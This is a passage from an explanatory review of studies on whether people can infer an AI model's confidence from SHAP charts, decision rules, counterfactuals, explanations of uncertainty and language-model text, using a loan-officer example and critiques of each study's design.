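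Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula that uses log-odds, like the SHAP charts:

log-odds that the AI is right, in the person's view = b + w × log-odds of the stated confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its score. Someone who takes the score at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. The researchers estimated that people started on average with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they treated a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 10% as about 29%, but took a stated 90% almost at face value.

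After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the person's surprise, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the probability they had expected. The change in w is also multiplied by the log-odds of the stated confidence. If the AI states 20% and is right, the surprise is positive but the log-odds are negative, so w falls. After many such trials, w can become negative, which means the person has learned to read the score backwards. People who mastered the reversed condition ended with an average w of −2.15. Those who didn't ended near zero, so they had learned to ignore the score but not to reverse it.

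This score was unusually easy to learn from because it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC was above 0.99, far higher than is typical of language models. The feedback was also immediate, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have.

Learning to read confidence from a chart is probably even harder. Zhang and colleagues' nine participants got feedback on all 60 cases, including the practice ones, and still did not follow the model more when it was confident. The model's confidence was a much weaker guide to its accuracy than the score in the dot experiment, so even someone who read the charts perfectly would have had less to learn from. But the participants also had to work out which part of the chart to look at, whereas people in the dot experiment saw a single number.

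## How much time and mental effort does it take, and when do people spend it?

The nine people who saw SHAP charts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had every bar they needed to work out the model's confidence. Perhaps they didn't know how, or perhaps it didn't seem worth the effort. A loan officer with a pile of applications also has to decide whether to work out the confidence from each chart, and that decision depends on how much work it takes and what the officer gains from it.

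### How people read weights and rules

Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while using two kinds of explanation for a neural network, a decision tree and a table of weights from a simpler model. The network sorted either wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they are edible. The screen labeled the two answers "Type 1" and "Type 2", so the students couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

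Some students predicted the network's answer by estimating a total from the weights. They multiplied each attribute's value by its weight, ignored the products that looked small, roughly added up the rest and checked whether the total was above or below zero. One student found the arithmetic too complicated when the total was close to zero. Others judged by eye. They remembered which weights were positive and which were negative, glanced at bars that showed whether each value was high or low, and formed an impression of whether the positives outweighed the negatives.

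With the tree, students compared the attribute at the top with its threshold, took the matching branch, and repeated this until they reached an answer.

These strategies are good enough to predict the network's answer, but not its confidence. An officer who skips the two shortest bars in the loan example still predicts "approve", but estimates the confidence at 85% instead of 69%.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 340 people. Another 300 had failed a short test of whether they could read the display, so the results cover only the roughly half who passed. Each participant got the tree, the weights or a random mix of the two, and predicted the network's answer in 40 cases. They could see the explanation on the screen in some cases and had to remember it in others. After each prediction, they saw the right answer.

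People who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines, while people working from memory were right 63.9% of the time for both. Being able to see the weights made no significant difference. Neither explanation was better overall. People did better with the tree for mushrooms when they could see the explanation (78.7% against 65.6%), and better with the weights for wines when they worked from memory (72.3% against 63.9%). The researchers chose cases in which each explanation matched the network 90% of the time, so even someone who followed one perfectly would have scored about 90%.

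### Trading accuracy against time

To find out which strategies people used, Rawshan and colleagues built a simulated reader, CoXAM, and fitted it to each participant's answers. The table shows how CoXAM did with each strategy when the explanation was on the screen.

| Strategy | Mushrooms | Wines |
|---|---|---|
| Following the tree | 74.6% in 9.2 seconds | 72.1% in 8.7 seconds |
| Approximate calculation with weights | 64.6% in 11.0 seconds | 48.6% in 11.4 seconds |
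| Judging the weights by eye | 49.4% in 11.2 seconds | 75.5% in 11.2 seconds |

These figures come from the simulation, not from measurements of people. The simulation assumes that each item takes one second to read and each mental calculation takes two, and the researchers did not try to match real response times. The table therefore can't show that people follow a tree about two seconds faster than they use weights. Participants took 51 minutes on average to finish the study, or about 38 seconds for each of its 80 questions, including the tutorials and feedback.

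The accuracy figures have more support. Across 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and display, the simulation's average accuracy was typically within about 2 points of people's. But different mixtures of strategies could produce the same averages, so a close match doesn't prove that people used these strategies as often as the simulated reader did.

The simulation's account of effort is still useful, because it makes the trade-off between accuracy and time explicit. It starts with how easy it is to see which side of a sum is winning:

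clarity = |sum of contributions| / sum of |contributions|

The vertical bars mean that minus signs are ignored. The four bars in the loan example add up to 1.8 and have a combined length of 3.6, so their clarity is 0.5. Clarity is 1 if every bar points the same way and 0 if the bars cancel out exactly. The reader then decides how much care to take, which affects both accuracy and time:

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × care × clarity / noise²))

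time = (care / clarity) × tanh(care × clarity / noise²)

Noise represents how error-prone the reader is, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. If noise is 1, the formulas give these results:

| Clarity | Care | Chance of being right | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 60% | 3.9 |

Taking twice as much care takes three to four times as long. It improves the reader's chances by 15 points on the clear chart but by only 5 on the unclear one. The simulated reader weighs this gain against the time:

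value = chance of being right − cost of time × time

If the time penalty is 0.05, taking extra care on the clear chart raises the value from 0.68 to 0.73. On the unclear chart, it lowers the value from 0.50 to 0.40, so the reader makes a quick guess instead. If officers behave this way, they will spend the least effort on charts whose bars nearly cancel out, which are often the charts for applications where the model's confidence is lowest.

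An officer couldn't reliably infer low confidence from a hard-to-read chart. Clarity depends only on the relative lengths of the bars, so, as with a chart in percentages, it can be the same for a confident prediction and an uncertain one. The formula also casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that calculation failed for wines because larger numbers made the sums harder, since larger numbers alone don't change the clarity.

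The simulation may explain why people found the tree harder to remember. A weight is a single number attached to an attribute, while each step down the tree requires the reader to recall an attribute, its threshold and where each branch leads. One mistake can send them down the wrong path. One student, for example, compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

### Why working backwards is harder

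In the second half of the experiment, people saw the network's answer and had to reverse it by changing one attribute as little as possible. Those with the weights could work out the change by dividing the total by one of the weights. In the earlier interviews, a student with a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for the mushroom's height worked out that the height had to fall by "3 point something". Others guessed how far to move a value. Students with the tree moved a value across a threshold, usually the one at the top of the tree or the one just above the answer. Some students repeated a change they had made before.

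For wines, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with the weights and 26.8% with the tree. For mushrooms, success rates didn't differ significantly between explanations. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for predicting answers, where guessing gives 50%. People also got no feedback this time.

The task does involve more work, because a person needs the size of the total as well as its sign, and then has to choose an attribute and calculate the change. Sometimes the chosen attribute can't change enough. One student lowered a wine's alcohol to the minimum, and the total still hadn't crossed zero.

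The calculation takes extra mental effort, and it can also mislead because the weights only approximate the network. In the simulation, exact calculation for mushrooms reversed the weights' answer 69.5% of the time but the network's answer only 48.9% of the time. A change just large enough to reverse one may be too small to reverse the other. An officer working out how close an applicant is to rejection could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still be wrong.

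### Do longer explanations take more work?

Rawshan and colleagues gave some people a short explanation, with two levels of the tree or three weights, and others a longer one, with three levels or six weights. Length made no significant difference to accuracy. This seems to conflict with the apartment study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people with an eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing what price the model would predict.

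The tasks may explain the difference. People can ignore the small terms when they need only a yes or no, but not when they have to estimate a price or a probability. So the length of a chart probably matters more to the officer than the wine and mushroom results suggest.

When Rawshan and colleagues increased the penalty for time spent in their simulation, the simulated reader looked at fewer attributes. They suggest that designers use such simulations to decide how many attributes to show. Citing *COGAM*, a 2020 paper by Abdul and colleagues, they add that developers could also build a limit on cognitive load into the explanation method itself. However, a shorter chart helps someone infer confidence only if its bars still add up to the full total.

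### Why a lower reported workload can mislead

Explanations sometimes make a task feel easier. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, 213 people adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker until it produced a soft-boiled egg. An AI recommended settings that were almost right. Participants cooked three eggs with only this recommendation, then three more with also an explanation of which settings to leave alone and how to adjust the rest. The explanation was a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text.

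| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 29% | 54% |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Effort (0–100) | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Rating of own performance (0–100) | 37.4 | 54.4 |

The three formats did not differ significantly in workload or success. Everyone cooked the eggs without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

The way the researchers combined the scales may explain why the overall NASA-TLX score did not change significantly. A higher performance rating meant people thought they had done better. If the researchers added this rating to the others without reversing it, its 17-point rise would have cancelled out most of the fall in the other ratings.

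These explanations reduced the work by narrowing down the settings people had to try. A SHAP chart doesn't do this for an officer who wants to know the model's confidence, because the officer still has to interpret the numbers.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found no clear change in mental demand when clinicians saw more than an AI's diagnosis. They asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images, first without the AI and then with its diagnosis. Later stages added the probability of each diagnosis, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally markings for areas of high and low confidence. Compared with the diagnosis alone, these additions changed mental demand by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and none of the changes was significant.

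Stress rose by 0.39 points when the display added the tumour's location to the probabilities (p = 0.015). This is weak evidence that the location itself was stressful, because the researchers made six such comparisons and every clinician went through the stages in the same order. With only 28 clinicians, the researchers could also have missed a moderate change in mental demand. Rezaeian and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Herm, which used chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, as evidence that cognitive load depends on the kind of explanation.

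Clinicians took about 50% longer when the AI's stated confidence was below 90% than when they saw only a diagnosis. When its stated confidence was 90% or higher, they took about as long as with a diagnosis alone. Some of the extra time may reflect harder images, but the pattern suggests that people slow down when they can see that a model is unsure.

Cau and Spano found a similar pattern in their loan experiment. People rated applications about 0.4 points easier on a seven-point scale when the AI's stated confidence was high. People also judged these applications more accurately, even though the AI was right less often on them. The applications may therefore have been easier for people to judge.

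Explanations that are harder to understand don't always come with a higher reported load. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than bar charts, but reported a lower load with counterfactuals when the AI was right.

A low workload rating may mean that an explanation was easy to use, as with the GAM charts that data scientists found less demanding than SHAP charts and read more accurately. It may also mean that people stopped trying, as the practitioners who hurried through static charts in *Interpretability Gone Bad* seem to have done. To know whether an explanation makes a model's confidence easier to infer, researchers need to measure how accurately people infer it as well as how hard they find it.

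### When is an explanation worth checking?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2023) argues that people choose whether to accept an AI's answer or engage with the task, either by solving it alone or by checking the answer. Engaging takes time and thought but avoids some mistakes. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

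The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). In some conditions, the AI's path appeared as a highlighted line, and in others as a written list of moves, such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so a careful reader could always find the mistake.

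The table shows the main results from the first, second and fourth studies. The estimates are on the scale of the statistical model, not in percentage points. A positive number means less overreliance.

| Change | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding a highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
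| Adding a highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted instead of written path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted instead of written path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where solving the problem alone took the most work. The interval for the easy mazes is wide enough to include an equally large effect, so it doesn't rule one out, although Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations made no difference there. They also chose easy mazes that everyone in a small pilot test had solved, so there was probably little overreliance to reduce.

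Written paths were no better than no explanation. They gave the same route as the highlighted line, but the reader had to trace each move on the maze. An officer who has to add up bars from a table faces a similar problem, because the information is all there but takes work to use.

The third study made mistakes even easier to see. For 16 people, the line stopped where the AI went through a wall, and for another 15, it turned blue there. Nobody in the blue-line group accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people reject an answer when its mistake is obvious, but software that could reliably detect the mistake could simply correct it instead of marking it.

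The fourth study gives the best evidence that people were choosing how much effort to put into checking. A clearer path might reduce overreliance because more people decide to check it, or because the same amount of checking finds more mistakes. The first three studies can't distinguish between these two reasons. In the fourth, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned a 50-cent bonus, even though the bonus didn't make the mazes or the explanations any easier. They were probably putting in more effort, although the study did not measure effort directly.

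### Putting a price on an explanation

In the fifth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues used a method called cognitive effort discounting, which measures how much pay people will give up to make a task easier. Each of the 76 participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The first offer for the option with an explanation was 50 credits.

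If someone turned down the explanation at 50 credits, the offer rose to 75. If they then accepted, it fell to 62.5. After five choices, the final offer was an estimate of the amount that would make the person equally happy with either option. Someone whose offer ended at 65 credits valued the explanation at 35 credits, the amount they were willing to give up for it.

People would give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29). In medium mazes, they would give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one (10 to 28). These results fit the theory that people value explanations that save them work. But 100 credits were worth only 10 cents in the medium mazes, so the highlighted path's advantage was worth less than 2 cents.

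The exact prices are also doubtful because of the paper's formula for adjusting the offers. Someone who accepts 50 credits and then 25 next gets an offer of 37.5, although they have just accepted less. The comparison between explanations is more trustworthy than the price of any one of them.

### Does the maze result apply to confidence?

The cost-benefit account may help explain why Bansal and colleagues found that explanations didn't improve accuracy, while González and colleagues found that they did. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging the sentiment of a review was too easy for an explanation to save much work, and that the explanations for the law-school questions were too hard to follow. Finding the answer to a factual question takes more work, so a relevant sentence from Wikipedia saves more. This interpretation fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known,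 and neither experiment measured the effort involved.

A maze path is also much better for checking an answer than most explanations are. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP gives only a rough idea of how a model reached its output and doesn't necessarily show whether the output is true.

The reasoning from the maze studies also applies to inferring an AI's confidence, although those studies did not ask anyone to do this. The officer would have to spend time adding up the bars to estimate the model's confidence, and that confidence may be a poor guide to whether the model is right. The effort is worthwhile only if the confidence is not already on the screen and knowing it could change what the officer does, such as sending an uncertain case to a colleague.

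### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking by using cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements. For example, the software may require people to wait before they see the AI's explanation, to give their own answer first, or to ask for an explanation if they want one.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing on people who changed the ingredients of a meal, for example to make it low in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, cognitive forcing made people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing makes relying on the AI take more effort, whereas a highlighted path makes the AI easier to check.

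The drop in acceptance of right answers matters because people who become more sceptical of every answer haven't become better at telling confident predictions from uncertain ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the nine participants with SHAP charts had to answer before they saw the model's prediction. This mild form of forcing did not lead them to follow confident predictions more often. Thinking about a case may not be enough to make people work out what the bars in the chart add up to.

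### Are some people more willing to make the effort?

Psychologists call how much a person enjoys effortful thinking their "need for cognition". They measure it with a questionnaire that asks whether people agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". People who score highly might read explanations more carefully.

Cau and Spano report that in the 2021 experiment on meals, people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking hard, generally performed better with cognitive forcing, although they liked and trusted it less than ordinary explanations. People with a low need for cognition found the task more mentally demanding. Forcing may therefore widen the gap between the two groups. Cau and Spano also describe a 2022 study by Gajos and Mamykina in which people saw an explanation but no recommendation from the AI before deciding. Those with a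 high need for cognition learned more from it.

In the hard mazes, however, need for cognition made no clear difference to how much explanations reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect these mazes were so hard that even people who enjoy thinking often gave up. In an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes, explanations made less difference to people with a higher need for cognition, perhaps because they were already checking the answers. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people above and below the median need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or reported difficulty.

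Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from this loan experiment with data from an experiment on choosing job candidates. For cases where the AI was wrong and its stated confidence was low, they compared explanations of the individual case with more general explanations of how the model works.

| Need for cognition | Copied the AI, general explanation | Copied the AI, explanation of the case |
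|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 11% |
| High | 17% | 24% |

This suggests that an explanation of the case helps people who dislike hard thinking to reject a doubtful answer, but makes people who enjoy it more likely to accept one. Perhaps people who study an explanation closely are more likely to find it convincing. But the result comes from only 133 decisions, and the difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.041). The fall among people with a low need for cognition was not significant on its own (p = 0.10). The percentages also clearly depend on the task, because the regression in the same paper implies that about 80% of people with a low need for cognition copied the AI when they were choosing job candidates and saw a general explanation, compared with 28% in the table.

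A lender therefore has little reason to choose loan officers by their need for cognition. The information shown on the screen may matter more. In the loan experiment, Cau and Spano asked participants to rank what had mattered most in each decision. Overall, participants ranked the facts about the applicant first, then the explanation, then the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. When the AI's confidence was high, however, they ranked this information about the AI above the explanation. People apparently pay less attention to an explanation when they can see that the model is sure.

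## Does explaining the confidence score itself make the task easier?

If a lender displays the model's confidence, the loan officer doesn't have to infer it, and in some experiments displaying a score was enough to make people follow high-confidence predictions more often. But the officer can't tell from a score of 69% why the model's confidence isn't higher or which facts to check. Several teams have therefore tried to explain the confidence itself. Most of their experiments test whether people can then predict the model's confidence in other cases, which is harder than reading a displayed score.

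### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, looked for counterfactuals that raise or lower the model's confidence without reversing its answer. The user sets a target, for example by asking why the model is 70% confident that an employee will leave and not 40%. The software then searches for an altered case that makes this sum as small as possible:

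distance from the original case + |confidence in the altered case − target|

The altered case must fall on the requested side of the target and get the same answer as the original. The distance formula divides each change by how much that feature typically varies, which puts years and euros on similar scales.

Suppose, as before, that each €1,000 of income adds 0.2 to the loan model's log-odds, and the officer asks why its confidence is 69% and not 80%. A confidence of 80% needs log-odds of 1.39 instead of 0.8, so the applicant would have to earn about €2,900 more. The officer learns more from this answer than from an ordinary counterfactual, which gives only the distance to a rejection. With the confidence at two incomes, the officer can work out how fast it changes between them.

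Le and colleagues define confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, or |2p − 1|, so the loan model's 69% becomes 38%, and a model that gives both answers equal probability scores 0.

They tried showing the result as a table and as a chart. The table puts the original case beside altered versions of it. In one example, the model is 57.8% confident that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000, and the table shows that this would fall to 42.1% if the person were a skilled specialist and 30.1% if they were a manager. The chart plots the model's confidence for every value of one feature, with everything else fixed. It makes peaks and trends easier to see, but only the table can show several features changing at once.

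Le and colleagues tested both versions on 180 people recruited online. Half saw a model that predicted incomes, and half saw one that predicted which employees would leave a company. Each of the ten questions described three people for whom the model gave the same answer, and participants had to pick the one it was most confident about. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and "Not enough information" scored zero. Guessing would therefore lose a point per question on average.

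The table gives the size of each difference in scores as a rank correlation, where 0 means no difference and 1 means everyone in one group outscored everyone in the other. Each group had 30 people.

| Comparison | Incomes | Employees leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Table and no explanation | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Chart and no explanation | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Chart and table | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

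People did much better with explanations than without, but the comparison favored explanations. People without them never saw a confidence score, so they could only guess how the model behaved. People with them saw scores for similar cases, and sometimes for the exact change in the question. One question described three people who differed only in occupation, and the explanation listed the model's confidence for the same three occupations. A plain list of past cases with their scores might have helped just as much.

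Both versions also raised people's trust in the model. Since nobody had to decide whether the model was right, the experiments can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

### How people used the tables and charts

In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) added an analysis of 1,112 comments in which participants explained their choices. Adding up the published counts gives a rough idea of accuracy, although a comment about two explanations could count twice.

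| | Incomes, table | Incomes, chart | Employees, table | Employees, chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 89% | 77% | 84% |
| Wrong | 13% | 7% | 15% | 13% |
| "Not enough information" | 7% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

When the question was about a category such as occupation, around nine in ten correct responses came from finding the matching case in the explanation. For numerical features, people had to spot a trend, and the tables sometimes made this harder. One participant saw that the model was most confident about an employee leaving at a daily rate of 400, the lowest in the table. Asked to choose between employees on 200, 201 and 247, this person picked 247 because it was closest to 400, although the trend implied 200. Other people with tables, but nobody with a chart, declined to answer because the person in the question had a different job from the one in the explanation.

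People with charts declined to answer in 15 responses because a value lay beyond the end of the chart, compared with three responses from people with tables. With both versions, some people read a trend backwards. Many also assumed that the model's confidence rose steadily with a category shown as a number, such as job level, which accounted for 39 wrong responses with tables and 21 with charts.

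A lender could avoid some of these mistakes by labelling categories in words and drawing each chart across the full range of likely values. Ranges helped in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), where ordinary counterfactuals significantly improved people's understanding of a model's predictions if they gave a range of values, but not if they gave a single value.

### Words that lower the confidence

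The bars that point towards rejection in the officer's chart are already a simple explanation of why the model's confidence isn't higher. Without them, its confidence in the loan example would be 85% instead of 69%.

Chen, Du and Ji (2022), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, applied this idea to text. In their example, a model is 69% confident that a film review is positive, and deleting "dreadful" and "hard" raises this to 93%. They call such words "uncertain words". Their simplest method deletes one word at a time:

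contribution = confidence with the word − confidence without it

A negative contribution means the word lowered the confidence. A second method, based on the same idea as SHAP, averages a word's effect over 200 random selections of the other words.

Five online workers assessed each explanation. They first guessed the model's label from the words that supported it most. Then they saw the model's answer and probability, with the uncertain words highlighted, and said whether deleting those words would raise the probability. The table averages the results over two language models and both methods.

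| Texts | Guessed the label | Predicted the change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 69% | 86% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 77% | 87% |
| Political tweets | 72% | 71% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that people understand explanations of uncertainty better than explanations of labels, but the two questions weren't equally hard. The researchers had chosen the uncertain words because deleting them tends to raise the probability, so "yes" was probably the right answer almost every time. Someone who always said yes could have beaten these scores. The study also had no group without highlights. The results suggest that most people found it plausible that these words counted against the label, and 71% wanted to see them alongside the usual explanation. They don't show that anyone could estimate the model's confidence, especially since its probability was on the screen.

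### Explaining doubt to medical experts

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, measured uncertainty in a different way. One part of their network compresses a case into a few numbers, which the model uses to make its prediction. Another part tries to rebuild the original case from those numbers. If it does this badly, the case is probably unlike the training data. The method weights each feature's rebuilding error by the feature's importance to the prediction, then adds up the results:

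uncertainty = importance 1 × error 1 + … + importance n × error n

Each term is that feature's share of the uncertainty, so the explanation can be read like an additive bar chart. In one case, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which the patient's smoking contributed 0.48. An oncologist said a yes-or-no answer about smoking was not enough: "We must know how much he smokes." Unlike a score alone, an explanation like this can help readers see what to find out next.

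The total isn't a probability, so subtracting it from 1 doesn't give the model's confidence. But it might reveal a mistake that ordinary confidence doesn't, such as the mistyped income of €600,000 that pushed the loan model's confidence to almost 100%, because a network that wasn't trained on such incomes would probably rebuild this one badly.

In a test of the method, five medical experts each judged nine predictions about the type of blood cell in an image. Three predictions were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts first saw the prediction and its uncertainty score and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. Even with the score, they agreed 12 of the 30 times they judged a wrong prediction. They then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty and reported whether this changed their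 confidence in the prediction.

The explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. For confident errors, the effect was mixed. In four of the 15 responses, experts reported more confidence in a wrong answer because the explanation matched what they had also found uncertain about the cell, which made the model seem more competent.

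The study had only five experts, so one person's habits could have changed the pattern. It also had no comparison group, and asking people right after an explanation whether it affected them may encourage them to say it did.

### The smallest change that would make the model certain

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, developed an earlier method that answers a more specific question: what is the smallest realistic change that would make the model certain? CLUE stands for Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations. It relies on a second model that turns a case into a short code and turns codes back into realistic cases. Starting from the original case's code, the software adjusts the code step by step to reduce

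uncertainty about the decoded case + distance from the original case

The user then sees what changed. Without the second model, the search might find a meaningless pattern of pixels that makes the model certain, or a loan applicant with an age of −10. Unlike Le and colleagues' search, CLUE can change the model's answer as well as its confidence, unless the user adds a penalty for changing the answer.

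Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on machine-learning graduate students, ten for each version of the survey. In each question, students saw one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The cases described law students or criminal defendants. The versions differed only in the source of the certain example.

| Source of the certain example | All 18 questions | Model certain | Model uncertain |
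|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Chosen by people | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Random | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Simple linear method | 53% | 21% | 93% |

All of CLUE's advantage over random examples came from cases where the model was certain. The other groups called most cases uncertain, probably because a participant in an earlier pilot study had paired each test case with a similar uncertain example. Students needed a well-chosen contrast to see which differences affected the model's confidence. Averaging the last two columns gives an AUROC of 0.84 for CLUE and 0.66 for random examples.

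This design is fairer than Le and colleagues' comparison, since every group saw one certain and one uncertain case with labels. The study is good evidence that the choice of example matters. But the participants already knew a lot about machine learning, so the study can't show that a loan officer would do as well. The significance tests also treated answers from the same student as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is with only ten people per version. In a smaller study with handwritten digits, five students who saw CLUE's changes got 88% right, compared with 67% for five who didn't.

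### Two things to read instead of one

Explaining the score gives the officer more to read, and the study with the largest groups found little benefit. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on each of eight factual claims or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open the two documents it had used. One group also saw reasons for the certainty, and another saw reasons for the verdict.

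| | Score only | Score and reasons for it | Score and reasons for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict, AI right | 73% | 71% | 76% |
| Used the verdict, AI wrong | 36% | 32% | 39% |
| Used the verdict, certainty high | 64% | 58% | 66% |
| Used the verdict, certainty low | 44% | 46% | 50% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 55% | 57% |

People's use of the verdict differed by 21 points between high and low certainty when they saw the score alone, and by 12 points when they also saw the reasons for it. The gap should have widened if explaining the score had helped people act on it. No difference between groups in use of the verdict was statistically significant.

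People rated the reasons as more helpful than the bare score (3.8 against 3.3 out of 5), but some found them confusing. For a claim about windmills that the AI judged false with 31% certainty, the explanation listed one passage that raised the certainty and two that lowered it. One of those two mattered because "expended to" in the evidence resembled "invested in building" in the claim. A reader has to keep track of the verdict, the certainty and whether each passage raised or lowered it. Fewer people also opened all the evidence, which is a drawback because the evidence was the best way to check the verdict. However, the explanations may have had little to add because the documents were easy to access.

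Some people misread the score before they get to any explanation of it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurses and shift planners saw forecasts with a shaded band that was wider on more uncertain days. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of checking its width, and short notes on how to read it didn't solve the problem.

None of the teams that explained a model's confidence reports a measure of mental effort, so their results can't show whether the extra explanation saves work or adds to it.

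### Can an explanation of uncertainty be wrong?

Le and colleagues' explanations are easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered case and see whether the confidence changes as stated. But one case can have many such explanations. *δ-CLUE* (2021) describes a search that finds a varied set of small changes to a single input, each of which makes the model more certain. An officer who sees only one explanation might check the applicant's employment history when another equally good explanation involves the size of the loan.

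CLUE also depends on the model that generates the altered cases. Antorán and colleagues found that a weak generator smooths away unusual details just by encoding and decoding a case. The explanation then highlights those details, whether or not they made the original model uncertain. Wang and colleagues avoid a separate generator, but they weight the uncertainty by feature importance, and attribution methods often disagree about which features are important.

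Deleting words has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues in which language models' confidence rose as words were deleted, even when too little text remained to support an answer. So a rise in confidence after a deletion doesn't prove that the deleted word had been lowering it. Readers may not notice such errors, and Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's output.

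## Do written explanations from language models convey the model's confidence?

A language model's written explanation usually leaves out the numbers needed to calculate the model's confidence. For example, a model might recommend approving a loan because the applicant has a steady income and a clean credit history, and it could write the same paragraph whether its confidence was 54% or 93%. A loan officer can read that paragraph without understanding log-odds, but has to judge the model's confidence from the wording, the argument and any mistakes in it.

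### What people infer from the text alone

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's estimates with the models' own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. For short trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

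In the first experiments, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence. The table compares their estimates with that confidence. The researchers calculated the calibration error by sorting answers into bands by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, so lower is better.

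| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUROC, model | AUROC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' confidence separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

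The choice of questions may explain some of this overestimation. The researchers included more low-confidence questions than usual, so GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated how well it did on these questions. The choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

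Participants estimated whether the answer was right, which is not quite the same as estimating the model's confidence. But most knew little about the subjects themselves. When they rejected a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the model's would have been right 39% of the time. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers (AUROC of 0.60 against 0.58). An experienced loan officer who knows the subject might do better.

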